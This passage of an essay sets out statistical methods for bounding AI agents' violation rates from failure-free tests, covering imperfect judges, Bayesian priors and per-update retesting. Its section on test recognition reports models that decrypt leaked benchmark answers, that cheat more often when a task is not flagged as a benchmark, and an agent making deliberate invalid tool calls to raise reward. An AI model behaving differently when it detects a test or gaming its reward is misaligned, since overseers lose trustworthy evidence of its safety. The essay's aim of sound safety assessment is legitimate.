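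When a test has no violations, the effective sample size gives only an approximate bound. The rule of three depends on the probability of a clean run, which can differ for the same ρ because the design effect describes only the variance of an average. Suppose 1 scenario in 34 is dangerous, and the robot commits a violation in 20% of its episodes there and in none elsewhere. Then ρ is about 0.2, and there is a 5% chance that 100 random scenarios include no dangerous one. The overall violation rate is 0.59%, close to the 0.62% bound from the effective sample size. But if the rate varies more smoothly between scenarios, following a beta distribution with the same ρ, the bound is only 0.22%.

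The tester also can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because every score is zero. The tester has to take a value from similar tests that did contain violations, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, in which each scenario counts as one trial and the bound is 3%.

The usual formula for error bars is not useful when a test records no failures. It gives a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of trials, so the standard error is zero when p is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the resulting interval has no width and wrongly suggests certainty. In their simulations of tests with 100 questions, 95% intervals from this formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, an approximation that works well on average,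 and consider the exact Clopper–Pearson interval too wide.

That advice is reasonable for comparing models' scores, but the exact bound is better for a safety claim. After 20 clean trials, the one-sided Wilson bound is 11.9% and the exact bound is 13.9%. An agent with a violation rate of 12% has a 7.8% chance of completing 20 clean trials, so the Wilson bound would be too low more often than the nominal 5% of the time.

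### When more clean trials reduce confidence

Trials can also depend on each other in sequence, for example if one failure leaves a system in a bad state. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two parameters, the probability x that a trial fails and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. The probability of n clean trials is

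(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1)

If λ equals x, the trials are independent and the probability of n clean trials is (1 − x)^n. With x = 0.001 and λ = 0.5, the probability of 3,000 clean trials is 22%, compared with 5% if the trials were independent, and supporting the same bound takes about twice as many trials. If λ is 1, every trial has the same outcome as the first, so the probability of a clean run is 1 − x, whatever its length. A system that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 would then pass any number of trials with probability 0.9999.

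Nobody can be sure that trials are independent, so Salako and Zhao calculate how confident a sceptical assessor should be. The assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and allows some chance that the trials are positively correlated. Salako and Zhao then use the most pessimistic interpretation consistent with these beliefs. As failure-free trials accumulate, confidence in the system rises, peaks and then falls towards zero.

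A simplified example shows why. Suppose an assessor considers three possibilities before the test:

- The violation rate is 1 in 100,000 and the trials are independent (90%).
- The rate is 1 in 1,000 and the trials are independent (9%).
- The rate is 1 in 1,000 and all trials share one outcome (1%).

The first 5,000 clean trials raise the probability of the low rate from 90% to 98.8%. The probability is 97.1% after 100,000 clean trials and 0.4% after a million. Even an agent with the low rate would average ten violations in a million trials, so a million clean trials suggests that something is wrong with the test.

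Salako and Zhao suggest two causes. The trials may be easier than real use, or the checker may miss failures. The assessor should investigate both before adding more trials. But the fall in confidence depends on the pessimistic starting point. In preliminary results, it was much weaker when the assessor gave some probability to the software having no faults, but that assumption is hard to justify for a large neural network. The model also can't represent an update that adds or removes faults, so it poorly describes a learning agent over several versions.

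### A checker that misses violations

If a checker catches a fraction s of violations, a trial has a *detected* violation with probability s × p, where p is the violation rate. A test with no detected violations therefore bounds s × p, and the tester has to divide that bound by s to bound p. If the checker catches 60% of violations, 3,000 trials with no detected violations support a bound of 0.1%/0.6 = 0.17%, and a bound of 0.1% takes 5,000 trials. This correction combines with the others, so the robot's 10,000 episodes, worth 480 independent ones, would give a bound of about 1% with the same checker.

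The 60% is an estimate. Suppose people prepare 50 examples of violations and the checker catches 30. To keep 95% confidence overall, the tester can allow a 2.5% chance of error in the estimate of s and 2.5% in the test. The lower limit for s is then 45%, and the bound is 3.69/(0.45 × 3,000) = 0.27%. This bound assumes that the examples resemble the violations the agent commits. If the checker always misses one type of violation, the test provides no evidence about that type.

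Many testers now use an AI judge, a language model that reads the record of each trial and flags violations. A judge can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags a fraction f of clean trials, the fraction it flags overall is q = s × p + f × (1 − p), and solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the equivalent formula for accuracy scores, with the judge's error rates estimated from a calibration set. When violations are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate f can greatly change the corrected rate. Suppose the judge flags 1.3% of trials, with s = 60% and f = 1%. The corrected rate is 0.3/59, or about 0.51%. If f is really 1.2%, the corrected rate is only about 0.17%.

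To certify that a failure rate is below a limit α, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, account for this uncertainty in the pass mark. The agent passes if the judge flags less than a fraction c of its trials:

c = a − 1.645 × √(a(1 − a)/n + α²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/n₀)

Here a = f + (s − f)α is the fraction of trials the judge would flag if the agent were exactly at the limit, n is the number of trials, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of violations and clean trials that people have labelled. With α = 1%, the same judge, 10,000 trials, 50 labelled violations and 1,000 labelled clean trials, a is 1.59% and c is 1.03%. The judge flags about 1% of trials even for an agent that never commits a violation, so this agent would pass only about 60% of the time. With 10,000 labelled clean trials, c rises to 1.30% and this agent would almost always pass.

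Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, and the limit in their main illustration is 25%. For a limit such as 1 in 1,000, having people review every trial the judge flags is often simpler. If the judge flags 1.3% of 3,000 trials, they have only 39 to review. The review removes the false alarms, so the tester only has to correct for violations the judge missed.

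A judge's error rates may not carry over to the next version of the agent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On answers to biology questions, the same judge scored 0.53 for one model and 0.18 for another. In one comparison, using a single calibration for two models led to a confident conclusion that the worse one was better. These judges were marking answers rather than looking for violations, but a learning agent could cause the same problem by changing its style. If an update lowers the share of violations that the judge catches from 60% to 30%, the correct bound doubles, even though the results look the same.

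### Picking the version that passed

An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If a developer tests 20 such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The developer may then release that version, report its 3,000 clean trials, and leave out the versions that failed.

A pass can be weak evidence even when the group includes a good candidate. Suppose 19 versions have violation rates at the limit, giving each a 5% chance of passing, and one has a tenth of that violation rate, giving it a 74% chance. The expected number of passes is 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 from the worse versions and 0.74 from the better one, so more than half of all passes would come from versions at the limit.

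The developer can correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each test can have only a 0.25% chance of passing a version at the limit, which takes about 6,000 clean trials per version instead of 3,000. Choosing a candidate with the first test and then running 3,000 fresh trials on that candidate alone usually takes fewer trials overall. If that candidate fails and the developer tests the runner-up, that test counts as another attempt. The developer also needs to choose the judge carefully, and Feng and colleagues advise doing so on separate data.

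A related problem is that information about a reused test suite can reach the agent. The developer may fix each failure and run the same tests again, or the tests may end up in the training data, as happened with the snapshot of Cursor's codebase. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research, had leaked onto the public web through papers, blog posts and code sites, and that in some cases the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

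If an agent has learned the correct behaviour for 2,900 of the 3,000 scenarios in a safety suite without learning anything that applies elsewhere, only the other 100 are evidence about new situations, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. The tester usually doesn't know how many scenarios have leaked, so drawing a fresh sample is safer than correcting the bound for leaks. An agent that learns from its own use can also learn from the test itself, unless the developer keeps the test sessions out of its memory and training data.

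### An agent that recognises the test

None of these corrections helps if the agent behaves differently because it is in a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. It often recognized tests by their format, such as an exam-style question.

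A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. A tester who saw only the 7% rate would have to multiply it by about five to get the 34% rate. The post calls its results tentative, and they come from a single artificial task, so five is not a general correction factor.

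Agents can also make worse safety decisions in tests than in comparable real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found this in six models in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling an agent that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for had an effect whose direction depended on whether the description was correct.

A tester therefore can't assume that a clean test is too favourable or that it is too harsh. Trials based on real conversations reduce the problem. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, signs that a model thought it was being tested appeared in such trials at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. If an agent could reliably recognise tests and violated rules only in real use, no number of clean tests would bound its violation rate. The developer would have to measure that rate in real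 use.

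## How far can prior knowledge reduce the number of trials?

A developer usually knows more about an agent than its test results. Engineers may have checked part of its code, or a similar agent may have worked for years without trouble. A Bayesian assessor can combine this knowledge with the trials by starting with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible violation rate. After each clean trial, the assessor multiplies the probability of each rate p by 1 − p, the chance of a clean trial at that rate, and rescales the results to add up to 1, so high rates lose probability fastest.

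An assessor who claims no prior knowledge might choose a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m are also clean is then

∫(1 − p)^(n + m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If a refund agent has handled 3,000 requests without a violation, its chance of handling the next 3,000 without one is 3,001/6,001, or about 50%. The chance is 95% only for the next 157 requests. The uniform prior doesn't help with upper bounds either. A bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95% takes 2,994 clean trials, one fewer than the formula without a prior.

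### Strong conclusions need strong priors

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived a similar result for systems that run continuously. After t₀ hours without a failure, and with no useful prior belief, the chance of another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system therefore needs a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of running another billion hours without a failure.

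They then worked out what an assessor would have to believe for a short test to be enough. Suppose a system needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and engineers can test it for only 1,000. Without prior belief, the chance after a clean test is 0.1%. For an assessor whose prior follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two settings a and b, the chance is

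((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a

With a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, this comes to 50% after the test, as required. Setting t₀ = 0 in the same formula gives the assessor's belief before the test, which was already 45.8%, so the 1,000 hours added about four percentage points. With a = 0.5, an assessor who ends at 50% has to start at 49.9%.

Prior knowledge can replace some testing, but to show a very low failure rate it has to replace nearly all of the testing. Littlewood and Strigini accepted such strong prior beliefs only if they had a scientific foundation, and doubted that software developers could usually provide one.

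### Finding the worst prior

A full prior also contains far more detail than anyone can justify, and when a test has no failures, the answer can depend heavily on that detail. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives an example. An assessor gives a system some chance of having no faults and, if it does have faults, treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This prior is less cautious than it looks. It implies that a faulty system would fail half of its trials on average, and a few clean trials nearly rule out a system that bad. If the chance of no faults is 50%, then after 100 clean trials the assessor is 99.5% confident that the next 100 will also be clean. Had the assessor assumed that a faulty system fails once in 114 trials, that confidence would be only 83%.

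Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. The assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000". Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer to the assessor's question.

The extra caution can greatly increase the number of trials needed. In an example from *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 clean trials to be 99% confident that the next 46 will also be clean. If the assessor trusts only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, the test needs 46,861 clean trials. The smaller number relied on how the prior spreads probability within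 each range, which nobody had justified.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. Their assessor has a confidence θ that the rate of fatal accidents per mile is at most ε, the developer's engineering goal, and wants to show that the rate is at most p, a less demanding limit. If nobody dies in n miles, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. Among the rates that meet the goal, ε is the one least likely to produce a clean record. Among the rates that break the limit, one just above p is the most likely to produce it. The odds that the cars meet the limit are then

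θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))^n

For 95% confidence the odds have to reach 19 to 1, which takes about

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a hundredth of that. With θ = 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 and need to grow only by a factor of 19/9, or 2.1, to reach 19 to 1. The required distance is 0.747/(1.079 × 10⁻⁸), or 69 million miles, compared with the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated without a prior. Zhao and colleagues also tried θ = 10%, and the other two rows below follow from the same formula.

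| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows how much the prior contributes. The assessor believes the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, while the conclusion is only that they are no worse. Someone who is already 95% sure of the stronger claim doesn't need a test to be 95% sure of the weaker one. The 95% also means something different in each approach. For Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, it describes how often the method errs. For the Bayesian 69 million, it is the assessor's probability that the claim is true, so it is only as reliable as the prior.

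No distance driven without a death can show that the rate is below ε, because the worst prior consistent with the assessor's limited beliefs puts the favourable 90% exactly at ε. If one person dies, the strong prior increases the distance needed. To show a rate of at most 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 1.15 billion miles, while one using the conservative method with θ = 90% needs 3.88 billion. The worst prior now puts the 90% at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues considered possible. A death would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so it is strong evidence that the true rate is higher.

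The worst prior depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that an upper bound calculated from the worst prior for the average failure rate is too optimistic. An assessor therefore has to settle the question before looking for the worst prior.

### The confidence horizon

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, define the confidence horizon as the amount of further use that a clean record can justify. Calculating it requires only one prior belief, the probability P that the system has no fault that could cause a violation, so that its violation rate is exactly zero.

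With probability 1 − P, the system has such a fault and an unknown violation rate q. Let x = (1 − q)^T, the chance that a faulty system completes T trials without a violation. Its chance of also completing the next kT trials is x^k. If the system has completed T clean trials, Bayes' rule gives the risk of at least one violation in the next kT:

risk = (1 − P) × x × (1 − x^k) / (P + (1 − P) × x)

The top line is the probability that the system is faulty, passes the first T trials and then fails in the next kT. The bottom line is the probability that it passes the first T. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, the formula simplifies to

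risk = x × (1 − x⁵)/(9 + x)

Nobody knows q, so the method uses the value that makes the risk highest. The table shows the risk for a system that has completed 3,000 clean trials and will run another 15,000.

| Violation rate if the system is faulty | Chance that a faulty system passes 3,000 trials (x) | Risk in the next 15,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300,000 | 99% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 28,000 | 90% | 3.7% |
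| 1 in 8,100 | 69% | 6.0% |
| 1 in 4,300 | 50% | 5.1% |
| 1 in 1,300 | 10% | 1.1% |

The risk is highest at an intermediate violation rate, because a system with a high rate would probably have failed already and one with a very low rate will probably get through the next 15,000 trials too. Setting the derivative of the risk to zero gives 54x⁵ + 5x⁶ = 9, so x = 0.69. The risk there is 6.0%, so the assessor can be at least 94% confident that the system will get through the next 5T trials without a violation.

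This calculation assumes a single value of q, although an assessor might consider many. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that a single value is the worst case, so spreading the probability over several values never lowers the assessor's confidence. A faulty system passes all the trials, past and future, with probability x^(k + 1). If x could take several values, the average of x^(k + 1) would be at least as high as x^(k + 1) evaluated at the average x.

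For the refund agent, which handles 300 requests a day, 3,000 clean requests would support 94% confidence that the next 50 days will pass without a violation. For the next ten days, the confidence would be 97.4%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. Most of this confidence comes from the prior. A 90% chance of having no relevant fault already implies at least a 90% chance of avoiding violations over any period, so the 3,000 trials added four percentage points for the 50 days and about seven for the ten.

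The horizon is an amount of use, and a growing fleet gets through it faster. Suppose a manufacturer adds vehicles at a constant rate and each vehicle does the same amount of driving. The fleet's total driving then grows with the square of time. If the record is t years long and the horizon is h years, the total at the end of the horizon is k + 1 times the total so far:

(t + h)² = (k + 1) × t², which gives h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t

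With k = 5, the horizon h is 1.45t. After one year without a mishap, it is about 17 months, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size.

| Future use as a multiple of past use (k) | Prior needed for 95% confidence | Prior needed for 99% confidence | Horizon after one year, constant fleet | Horizon after one year, steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% | 2.4 months | 1.1 months |
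| 1 | 82% | 96% | 1 year | 5 months |
| 5 | 92% | 98% | 5 years | 17 months |
| 10 | 93% | 99% | 10 years | 28 months |
| 100 | 95% | 99% | 100 years | 9 years |

When the period being predicted is much longer than the period observed, the prior has to be nearly as strong as the conclusion, as in Littlewood and Strigini's example.

Starting mass production can abruptly shorten the horizon. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap. With k = 5, those 120 vehicle-months support another 600, or ten years for the same five vehicles. If a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet uses up the 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon above 15 months.

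Software can spread faster than vehicles. If use of an agent doubles every month, total use grows sixfold in log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 months. With k = 5, the horizon therefore stays at about 2.6 months, however long the clean record becomes.

### Where would a 90% belief come from?

The calculation is sound, but it is useful only if someone can justify a 90% belief that the violation rate is zero. Careful development alone does not justify that belief. Bishop and colleagues note that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

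Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that the belief that a product has no faults could come from the developer's record of similar products that turned out to have none, or from a verification method known to catch nearly all faults. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for track records, n successes in n projects give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a developer starting without prior knowledge would need eight faultless products to reach 90%. Those products would also have to be similar enough to the new one, and nobody can be certain that a product has no faults just because it has never failed. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed an experiment to test whether confidence in the absence of faults leads to sound predictions of failure-free operation.

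The belief that the violation rate is exactly zero is hard to defend for a large neural network. A language model that picks its words at random from a distribution can produce almost any output, so its rate is unlikely to be zero unless something outside the model blocks violations. Bishop and colleagues do not expect a learned driving system to have a rate of zero either. They suggest basing the belief on a safety monitor, a separate and much simpler system that checks for danger and can take over. For example, a monitor might brake when a laser sensor detects that the car is approaching a fixed obstacle too fast. Engineers may be able to verify such a monitor thoroughly, even though they can't verify the network that drives.

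This is a good answer where one simple check covers the whole safety rule. A filter that blocks deletions outside a project folder could plausibly merit a 90% belief. But no comparably simple check can determine whether a refund was justified, since that may depend on what the customer wrote and what the shop had promised. Similarly, Bishop and colleagues consider the belief plausible for vehicles with limited tasks in closed sites such as mines, but do not claim it for cars sold to the public, because dangers in traffic can be too complex for a simple monitor to detect or resolve.

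Even a verified monitor can't be judged apart from the system it protects, because that system determines which dangers the monitor has to handle. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) reports collisions when brakes were weaker or a mass was greater than a safety filter assumed. The assessment also depends on the logs used. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that logs which don't separate missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

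An assessor can replace the belief that the failure rate is zero with a belief that it is very low. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the refund agent's rate is at most 1 in a million. In the worst case, all of that 90% falls on a rate of exactly 1 in a million, and confidence that the next 15,000 requests will be free of failures drops from 94% to about 92.6%. The drop grows with the number of future requests. If the assessor can only justify a limit of 1 in 1,000, the method will never predict a lower rate, even after a billion clean trials.

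### After an update or a mishap

The horizon assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, during the record or afterwards. Bishop and colleagues expect this to hold for some industrial vehicles, but to hold for cars under active development only in the short periods between upgrades. A learning agent would therefore have to start a new record after each update, unless its developer could show that the update did not make it less safe. Old evidence can lose much of its value even when only the system's surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which 1,000 clean scenarios from one season replace only about 120 in the next, although the assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous.

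A single mishap removes all confidence. The violation rate then cannot be zero, and since the assessor stated no belief about the rate of a faulty system, it could be close to 1 in the worst case. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this as the right response for a critical product. If a system that people considered practically faultless fails because of its design, they normally take it out of service and investigate.

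That is reasonable early on, when a failure would be a strong sign of trouble, but a large fleet will eventually have failures even if it is acceptably safe. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 100 million has about a 10% chance of failing in its first 10 million trials and a 50% chance in its first 70 million. To keep some confidence after a failure, an assessor needs a further belief, such as that the system is probably very reliable, if not perfect. Salako and Muhammad show that without such a belief, no number of later successes restores any confidence under the conservative method.

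Developers may prefer to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. This is less strict than it seems, because it discards the failure along with the earlier successes. Salako and Muhammad describe a more cautious rule from Littlewood and Wright, in which developers keep the whole record and assume that the fix changed nothing. Suppose a test requires 4,602 clean trials under a uniform prior, and the system fails on trial 1,000. A developer who starts again finishes after 5,602 trials in total, while the cautious rule requires 9,229.

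## Does evidence about one version count for the next?

Evidence about one version does not count for the next unless something links the two. An update can leave a policy almost unchanged or make it break a rule in every trial, and a test of the old version cannot show which happened. Without a link, the count of clean trials restarts at zero after each update.

Restarting is expensive when updates are frequent. An agent that gets a new version every five hours, as Cursor's Composer did in March, goes through 1,752 versions a year. A bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean trials per version, or 5.3 million a year. Even then, each test has a 5% chance of passing a version that is exactly at the limit, so if every version were that bad, about 88 of them would still pass. To be 95% confident that all the bounds hold at once, the developer can divide the 5% by 1,752. Each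 version then needs

n = ln(1,752/0.05)/0.001 ≈ 10,500

clean trials. That makes about 18 million a year, or 35 a minute, day and night. The number per version rises only 3.5 times, although each test is 1,752 times as strict, because it depends on the logarithm of the permitted error. A company that can run thousands of coding tasks in parallel could afford this. For vehicles, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, write that repeating substantial operational testing for each new version "seems unaffordable".

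Developers can instead combine the clean trials of successive versions, but this bounds only the average violation rate. If the violation rates in n trials are p₁, p₂ and so on, the probability that all n are clean is at most e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)). If all n are clean, developers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rates add up to less than 3, so their average is below 3/n. If the refund agent handled 109,500 requests in a year without a violation, the bound on the average rate over the year's versions is about 1 in 36,500. But with an update every five hours, the latest version handled only 62 of those requests. If the earlier versions had a rate of zero, the latest could have a rate of up to 3/62, or 4.8%. The 62 requests alone support practically the same bound.

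The average failure rate of earlier versions would help predict the next version's rate if all the versions were independent products of one stable process. Nuclear engineers make this kind of assumption when they model the failure rates of similar systems as draws from one distribution. It fits a learning agent badly because each version is a modification of the one before, so a fault can persist or grow across updates.

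### When the new version is probably no worse

Regulators often accept a weaker link between an old system and its replacement. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires that a changed system be at least as safe as before. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much confidence in a new system is justified by the belief that it is at least as safe as the old one.

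Suppose an assessor knows that the old version's violation rate is pA, and has confidence c that the new version's rate is no higher. With probability 1 − c the new version is worse, and the assessor has stated no limit on how much worse, so its rate could be 1. The expected rate of the new version is then at most

c × pA + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − pA)c

If the old rate is 1 in 10,000 and c is 99%, the bound is 0.0099% + 1%, or about 1%, which is a hundred times the old rate. Nearly all of it comes from the assessor's 1% doubt about the update. A better record for the old version would hardly help, since even an old rate of zero would leave the bound at 1%. To keep the bound on the expected rate within twice the old rate, the assessor's doubt would have to be no more than about 1 in 10,000.

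A short test of the new version removes most of this doubt, because a version that usually fails will fail almost immediately. In the same example, 100 clean trials reduce the worst-case expected failure rate from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 7,300. The remaining doubt concerns failure rates near 1 in 100, which are high enough to matter but would still produce 100 clean trials about a third of the time. However, no number of clean trials can bring the worst-case expected rate below 1 in 10,000, because the assessor believes only that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues show that this limit disappears if the assessor gives the old system some chance of having no faults.

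So a justified confidence of 99% would greatly reduce the testing needed. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that it could come from a programmer's record of fixing bugs without adding new ones, or from knowing that the new system is the old one with an extra safety check. They knew of no case in which anyone had quantified this confidence. They also warn that if a component's specification is wrong, a version that is more reliable by that specification can make the whole system less reliable. There is much less basis for confidence in an update that adjusts all the weights of a neural network to increase a reward. For example, Composer's deliberate invalid tool calls came from updates that increased the reward as specified.

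Doubt also builds up with each update. If each update independently has a 99% chance of not making the agent worse, there is only about a 50% chance that none of the first 69 does. An agent updated every five hours reaches 69 updates in about two weeks.

Using the old version's distribution of possible failure rates as the prior for the new version can be too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and the new version completes 1,000 clean trials. With this prior, the trials practically rule out a rate of 1 in 100, and the expected rate is about 1 in 96,000. But the update may have improved a bad version only partly, from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 780, and a version with that rate has a 28% chance of completing 1,000 clean trials. If the assessor allows for this possibility, the expected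 rate could be as high as 1 in 3,500. The gap is narrower with the smoother distribution in one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, where the worst-case expected rate is 1.7 times the one from the reused prior after 10,000 clean trials and about three times after 100,000.

Each addition to the old version's record also tends to add less confidence as the record grows. In Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' example of a car that moves from one season to the next, adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios to 200 from summer raises confidence from 84% to 90% that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Further winter driving adds little, because the assessor's prior beliefs limit how far it can raise that confidence. The example does not cover changes to the software.

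### Do repairs count as progress?

A developer might use the trend in past failures to predict that the system keeps getting better. This goes further than assuming that updates do no harm. In reliability growth modeling, engineers test a program until it fails, fix the bug and test again, then fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extend it to the current version.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment with six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. The fitted curve puts the failure rate due to the kth bug at

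e^(0.2358 − 1.415k)

so each bug is about four times rarer than the one before. To reach the flight computer's target of fewer than 3 failures in 10^15 inputs, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs. The 23rd would cause a failure once in 1.07 × 10^14 inputs on average, and at ten inputs a second, finding it would take 340,000 years. For the six programs, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The model needs less testing than a direct demonstration, but it still has to wait for very rare bugs to appear.

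For a modest target, this could save a worthwhile amount of testing. By the same curve, getting below 1 failure in a million inputs means removing nine bugs, and the ninth would appear after about 268,000 inputs, or seven and a half hours. Demonstrating that rate directly takes three million inputs without a failure. But the saving depends on whether a curve through six points continues to hold. The curve also describes programmers removing one known bug at a time, whereas a training update changes many weights at once and so can add faults as well as remove them.

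A more cautious approach gives no credit for repairs. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) starts from the real case of a reactor's software-based protection system, whose failure rate had to be below 1 in 1,000 demands. One proposal was to repair the system after a failed test and repeat the same test from the beginning, which would let a system that never improves eventually pass if engineers tested it often enough.

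Littlewood and Wright instead count every trial and failure so far, so the total trials required depend only on how many failures have occurred. They calculated these totals using a uniform prior for two ways of stating the target.

| Failures so far | Total trials for 99% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Total trials for 99% confidence that the next 46 are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
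| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the target in the middle column, a system that fails on trial 1,000 needs another 5,635 clean trials after the repair, more than the original test required. If it fails on trial 4,000, it needs only 2,635. Littlewood and Wright prefer the target in the last column, partly because users care about future failures and partly because that target always requires a longer test after a repair than the one the system failed. Under it, each failure adds roughly one more full test to the total.

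Both columns are based on the assumption that the violation rate stays the same. This assumption is cautious if the repair removes a fault and breaks nothing else. But Littlewood and Wright concede that a bad repair could make the system worse by any amount, and their model does not cover this. Applying these rules to a learning agent would mean assuming, with complete confidence, that no update makes it worse.

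### Testing an update on recorded data

A developer who cannot assume that an update is harmless can test it before release, and old data can sometimes supply the trials. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, describe a procedure for this:

1. Record episodes of the current policy, with the probability it gave to each action.
2. Put a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
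3. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy.
4. Use the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's average reward, at confidence 1 − δ.
5. Release the candidate if the bound is at least as high as a chosen baseline, such as the current policy's performance. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and keep the current policy.

Because the test data play no part in choosing the candidate, the chance of releasing a policy below the baseline is at most δ.

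Step 4 evaluates a policy that has never run, which is called off-policy evaluation. The method gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would produce more often than the old policy would. Each step has a ratio, the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's, and the episode's weight is the product of these ratios. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses this method to compute a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance.

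Suppose the refund agent either acts alone or asks a person at each step. The current version asks 20% of the time, and the new one would ask 40% of the time. Steps where the agent asked get a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and steps where it acted alone get 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The average weight is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the estimate is right on average. The average squared weight is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.5625 = 1.25 for one step and 1.25^T over T independent steps. Dividing the number of existing episodes by 1.25^T gives roughly the number of fresh episodes they are equivalent to.

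| Steps per episode | Worth of 10,000 old episodes if asking rises from 20% to 40% | Worth if asking rises from 20% to 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 9,975 |
| 10 | 1,074 | 9,753 |
| 20 | 115 | 9,513 |
| 50 | less than 1 | 8,826 |

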